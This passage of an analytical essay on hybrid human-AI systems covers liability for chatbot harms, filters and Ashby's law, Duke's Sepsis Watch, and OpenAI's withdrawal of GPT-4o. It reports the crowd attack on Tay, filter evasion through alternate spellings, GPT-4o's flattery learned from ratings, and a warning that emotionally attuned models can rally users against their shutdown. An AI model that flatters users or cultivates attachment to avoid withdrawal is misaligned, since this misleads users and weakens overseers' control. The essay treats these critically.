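Injured people can most easily seek compensation from the company that made or sold the machine, because it has a known address and usually money or insurance. Public authorities can also act against it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with many claims like those Meta had recently settled. Regulators in several countries also turned to X and xAI over Grok's images. A named operator such as Vasquez is easy to prosecute but can seldom pay large damages.

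An anonymous crowd is much harder to hold liable. Someone injured by the result of an attack like the one on Tay would have to find out from the platform which accounts took part, probably with a court order, and then identify the people behind them, some of whom might live abroad. She would also have to show that each person's message made a difference, which every sender could deny if the others' messages were enough to cause the harm. Even a successful claim might bring in less than it cost. Some contributors have done nothing unlawful. The people who pressed the thumbs-up button on ChatGPT's flattering answers, for example, had no legal duty to consider how OpenAI would use their ratings.

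The EU rule on third parties partly solves the problem of the crowd. The directive's preamble gives the example of somebody who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If a crowd exploited a defect in a chatbot and caused an injury the directive covers, the victim could claim the full amount from the company without identifying any attacker. The company could try to recover money from the crowd but would get very little, so in practice it would pay the crowd's share. This gives it a reason to prepare for hostile users. But Zoe Quinn could not have used the directive over Tay's insults unless they had caused medically recognised harm. If a court found that the chatbot was not defective, the company would owe nothing under the directive, and the victim would have a claim only against people she couldn't find.

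## What can be repaired or steered, and by whom

After Tay failed, Microsoft could directly change the chatbot but not its users. In *Hybrid Information Systems*, Boyd argues that changing the chatbot solved nothing because it was not the source of the problem. He treats this as a general difficulty with hybrid systems and concludes that they need "very different systemic approaches", but he does not say what these would be.

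Tay itself contributed more to the outcome than Boyd suggests, because similar attackers failed against another chatbot. Quartz quotes Lauren Kunze, the head of the chatbot platform Pandorabots, who says that people organised on 4chan several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and never succeeded. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for how many people took part. If it is right, malicious users alone were not enough to cause Tay's failure.

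Boyd also wrongly assumes that people have to fix a problem at its source. A town can build a wall against a river it can't alter, and Microsoft could have removed Tay's repeat command without reforming anyone on Twitter. Zo's keyword blocks were a poor repair because of what they blocked, and a different change to Zo might have worked better.

People's behaviour can be changed too. The miners who shared one pay note stopped making work for each other, and participants in the die-roll experiments cheated less when they had to state the lie explicitly. Boyd is right that these effects are less certain than the effect of editing a list of blocked words. But the effect of retraining a neural network is also uncertain, so the difference in certainty is between designed and self-organising components, and a machine can contain both.

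There are at least five places to intervene in a hybrid system, and different people control them.

| What changes | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The machine's outputs | The company that runs it |
| What the machine learns from people | The company and its reviewers |
| Who has access | The company, sometimes under orders from a regulator |
| People's incentives and norms | Employers and platforms for incentives, mostly the people themselves for norms |
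| The institution around the machine | Managers, staff, regulators and lawmakers |

### Filtering the output

A company can block or replace a machine's output without understanding how the machine produced it. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled some Black people as gorillas. Quartz reports that Google had trained the software mostly on white faces. Google apologised and blocked the labels "gorilla", "monkey" and "chimp" instead of adding more varied pictures. This prevented that insult, but the software presumably couldn't label real gorillas either, and the block didn't improve its recognition of Black faces.

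Word filters have similar side effects. In the early 2000s, chat-room filters turned "embarrassing" into "embarr***ing", while people who wanted to swear replaced letters with symbols.

Some filters consider more than single words. Automat, a chatbot company, uses "troll models" to distinguish angry customers with real requests from people who swear at the bot for no reason. Its bots answer crude messages with a stern-faced emoji. Automat's chief executive told Quartz that this generally works really well, but he gave no error rates.

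### Why fixed rules fall behind

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, explains why inventive users defeat fixed rules. Suppose that a controller faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, and that no response has the same result against two disturbances. The number of different outcomes is then at least

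D/R

For example, suppose attackers know 12 tricks for getting a slur out of a chatbot, and each countermeasure defeats only one trick. If the company has three countermeasures, it stops three tricks and the other nine get through. There will be at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes, and only one of them is the harmless reply the company wants. The company needs 12 countermeasures to get that reply every time.

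Users can often increase D faster than a company can increase R. Suppose a filter blocks only the spellings on a list, and people can write each letter of a five-letter word in three ways, such as "a", "@" and "4". The word then has 3⁵ = 243 spellings. If people can also choose whether to put a full stop in each of the four gaps between letters, it has 243 × 2⁴ = 3,888. Each new trick multiplies the number of spellings that the company has to add to its list one by one.

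Under Ashby's law, a fixed rule can still be useful if the same few steps work against many disturbances. For example, a program that turns symbols back into letters and removes full stops before checking the word can catch all 3,888 spellings. The company can also reduce D. If it replaces the chatbot's text box with ten buttons, an attacker has only ten things to try, but the chatbot also loses much of what people want from it.

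People have to keep maintaining some automated systems. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe Automod, a program that moderators on the discussion site Reddit use to enforce their communities' rules. It takes over tedious tasks but doesn't necessarily reduce the moderators' workload, because they have to update it as users change their behaviour and language, and answer many messages from people it has banned by mistake.

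### Checking what the machine keeps

Kunze credits a limit on what Mitsuku learns for its resistance. Pandorabots' chatbots can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything new before a chatbot retains it for all users. This approval step interrupts the feedback loop between the users and the machine. If Tay stored messages from some users and reused them with others, the same step could have prevented that. It would not have stopped the repeat command, which needed no memory.

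The main side effect of human review is slower learning. Suppose users send a chatbot 100 new remarks a minute, about the rate at which Tay seems to have posted, and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each. The company would need 17 reviewers working at all times. It could save money by considering fewer remarks, but the chatbot would then learn less from its users. Reviewers also have their own blind spots, and they may become less attentive if nearly everything they see is harmless.

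Human approval of individual items works best when a single item can do the damage. A reviewer can recognise a message that denies the Holocaust. She would see nothing wrong with one thumbs-up for a friendly answer, or with one person's judgement that a group of faces looked sad. But many such thumbs-ups together may have helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users, and 5,000 slightly biased judgements of faces produced a much more biased network. A company has to test the retrained model to find such faults, and be ready to restore the old version, which OpenAI did in April 2025.

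### Limiting who has access

A company can also limit access by group, which lets it loosen its rules for some users while protecting others. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had introduced software in most markets to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18, and that it was working on a version that would give adults more freedom.

The software will mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the software classifies 90 per cent of each age group correctly. It will restrict 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the people it restricts will be adults. The other ten minors will get the adult version. Adults could correct the mistake by proving their age, but they would have to give the company more personal information. Bans usually apply to an account, so a determined person can evade one by opening another account.

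### Changing incentives and norms

A penalty can weaken the norm it is supposed to support. Bellman, Botev and colleagues, in *Socially-Sensitive Systems Design*, retell the case of a nursery that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Parents then came even later. They seem to have stopped thinking of lateness as inconsiderate to the staff and started treating it as something they could pay for. When the nursery dropped the fine, parents did not go back to being punctual.

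A network that charged people for each offensive post could have the same problem, because the charge would deter some people but might make others feel they had bought permission. Habits may also persist after a machine is removed, as they seemed to when drivers lost automatic steering.

Incentives are easier to change than norms because an employer can rewrite a pay agreement but can't order people to find something shameful. Software that enforces a norm doesn't settle whether the norm is right. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that Wikipedia editors who deal with bots that police the site mainly criticise the legitimacy of the norms, not the penalties, so a more accurate bot would leave most of those disagreements unresolved.

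### The nurses who made a warning tool usable

Staff sometimes change the institution around a machine without being asked. In November 2018, Duke University's hospital system in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a program that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can shut down organs. Doctors can treat sepsis if they recognise it early, but its symptoms resemble those of other illnesses. The program scored emergency patients every hour and flagged those at risk in a tablet app.

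*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the hospital fitted the app into its work. The emergency doctors were responsible for diagnosing sepsis but had no time to watch another app, so the hospital gave the job of watching it to its rapid response nurses. If the app showed a high risk, a nurse had to telephone the doctor in charge.

These calls were awkward. The nurses and doctors worked in different parts of the hospital and often didn't know each other, according to Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, which PS News republished in 2023. The calls also reversed the usual chain of command. Royer (2020), who summarises the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that the nurses had not seen the patients and that the app didn't explain its scores. A nurse therefore had to persuade a busy superior using a score she couldn't explain.

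Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* explains that the nurses worked out how to approach the doctors by using what they knew of the doctors' schedules, asking how the doctors were to judge their mood, and drawing on their own clinical expertise. Hao reports that they decided to make one call a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because it mended working relationships that the tool had disrupted. They found that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

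The repair gave the nurses more to do, and if they really called only once a day, some warnings must have waited for hours, which matters because the disease needs early treatment. It also depended on the tact of particular people. A hospital can make such a repair last by turning it into a procedure and giving staff time for it. Another hospital that bought only the software would have to develop the repair again. Elish told Hao that developing the tool specifically for Duke's emergency department was key to its success.

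It is less clear how much patients gained. Hao reports a dramatic fall in deaths from sepsis, but relies on anecdotal evidence from managers and clinicians. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped develop the tool, says that Duke doubled its compliance with a standard set of treatments due within three hours. But CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports on a systematic review that found no evidence linking such compliance to fewer deaths. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls helped by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, regardless of what the app predicted. A trial could test this by having some nurses make reminder calls without the app.

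Elish had written about Sepsis Watch with its developers in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), so she was not a complete outsider. Even so, there is good evidence that the nurses made the tool usable, though much weaker evidence that it saved lives.

### Switching the machine off

Boyd writes that people "can always regain control" of a self-organising machine, because they can switch it off as a last resort. Microsoft could easily switch off Tay because hardly anyone depended on it. OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o.

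In early August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model as an option within days (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Business customers could still use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains, and software developers kept their access for the time being.

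Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts made with the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work, and about 27 per cent described an attachment to it as a companion or friend. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind losing the model had little reason to use the hashtag.

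Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned their private complaints into a collective protest about rights. She acknowledges that her data show which statements went together but not what caused the protest, so they can't fully support this conclusion. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified roughly 57,000 posts from the movement. About 10 per cent mainly concerned users' rights and AI governance, while 30 per cent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their view of the company.

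OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o switched off in August, but it brought the model back because some subscribers said they needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. Subscribers can also cancel, so the more people depend on an AI system, the more a company stands to lose by withdrawing it, even if doing so is technically easy.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. This can happen even if the model doesn't want anything. The warning is worth taking seriously because a company may be slower to remove a harmful model if the people it harms defend it. But the users who protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o weren't necessarily wrong. Someone who had built a business around it had an ordinary reason to object to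 losing it overnight.

The second withdrawal was better prepared. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, and by then it had used the feedback to change the personality of newer models and let people adjust their warmth. It also reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had made other models the default and restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. And 0.1 per cent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would be 500,000 people. Making the newer models warmer could also bring back some of the flattery, which may be part of what people miss, so OpenAI would have to test for that.

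A company can stop a machine on its own computers, as Boyd says, but this doesn't always give anyone control of the wider system. People may try to continue what they were doing with the machine. When the AI companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, according to research by Banks that Lai describes. A company also can't recall a model that other people have downloaded. And where a machine runs a plant, switching it off hands control to operators who may be out of practice.

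### Repair and redress

Repair changes a system so that a failure does not recur, while redress remedies the harm to those who suffered it. People can provide either without the other. When Reddit's moderators reinstate someone whom Automod banned by mistake, they give that person redress. But if they don't change the rule that triggered the ban, Automod may ban someone else for the same reason.

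Microsoft stopped Tay's insults by taking it offline, but this did not make up for the ones Zoe Quinn had already received. X later limited Grok's image editing, but this could not undo the copies people had already made of its pictures. Damages, by contrast, compensate a victim without changing the machine, though a company may change it because of the cost.

The people who can repair a system often can't provide redress. Duke's nurses could improve the way warnings reached doctors, but they couldn't compensate the family of a patient the app had missed. That would be up to the hospital, its insurer or a court. An insurer can pay for somebody else's mistake, but it can't sincerely apologise for it.

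Redress can also work against repair. OpenAI gave people back something they had lost when it restored GPT-4o, but it also brought back a model known for pleasing its users.

### Letting the participants govern

The GPT-4o protesters could influence OpenAI's decision but had no vote on it. *Self-governing systems* (Pitt et al., 2025) considers systems in which people and AI would pursue their shared and private interests under rules they had agreed on and could change, without outside control.

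One example from Pitt and colleagues is a shared office where an energy-saving program turns off the lights and heating, and the workers keep turning them back on. The workers could settle this by agreeing on a minimum temperature and a procedure for changing it. More generally, Pitt and colleagues want rules on who may join, how to change the rules, how to monitor compliance and how people can appeal. They also want limits on what the participants may decide. People's consent should be informed, meaningful and revocable, and human values should take priority as long as AI systems are not persons.

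Ashby's law gives this idea some support. People inside a system can see new behaviour early and respond in ways that a distant designer did not plan for. But a small group may take over. Pitt and colleagues cite a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. People with more education, time and contacts could come to dominate the decisions. If 200 members of a community of 10,000 vote, 101 of them can decide for everyone. On an open network, those 101 could be the sort of people who attacked Tay. Restricting membership would help, but somebody would have to choose the first members without a members' vote.

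Participants can also choose something that is bad for them. ChatGPT users had already influenced GPT-4o through their ratings, which may have made it flatter them more. Pitt and colleagues could fairly answer that pressing a rating button is not deliberation, and they warn against turning a measure into a target. But they would still need to show that deliberation leads to better choices, because their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no trial.

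People have practical experience with parts of the proposal. The miners organised their own work around a machine that did not adapt. Wikipedia's community documents, approves, registers and tags the bots that edit its pages, and people decide which bots to allow. Pitt and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on self-governing institutions. Some of these institutions lasted for generations, but they consisted of people. No one has yet tested whether people and AI systems can make rules together over a long period.

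### Regulating the mix of machines

A company can repair its own machine and still leave a danger that comes from many machines behaving alike. Suppose five trading programs each have a one-in-ten chance of selling heavily in a given minute. If they decide independently, all five will sell together in one minute in 100,000. If they follow the same rule and react to the same news, they will do so in one minute in ten. Testing each program separately would give the same one-in-ten result in both cases.

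Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore argue that policymakers should pay attention to the diversity of machines as well as the quality of each one. Their best example of a diverse system that people govern successfully is Wikipedia, which coped when an important bot failed. But they note that diversity can also make communication more complicated and uncertain on a smaller scale.

People have tried to limit the advantage of speed in financial markets. An exchange can collect orders over a short interval and process them as a batch, so that a program gains little by being a fraction of a second faster. But everyone then has to wait for the next batch. Batching also slows the programs down without making them more varied, so several can still all sell at the same time.

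Tsvetkova and colleagues give no example of a regulator directly setting the mix of machines, and it would be hard to do. The regulator would need to know how the programs react to the same event. It couldn't learn this by counting the companies that own them, because programs from five companies may all rely on the same language model or data source.
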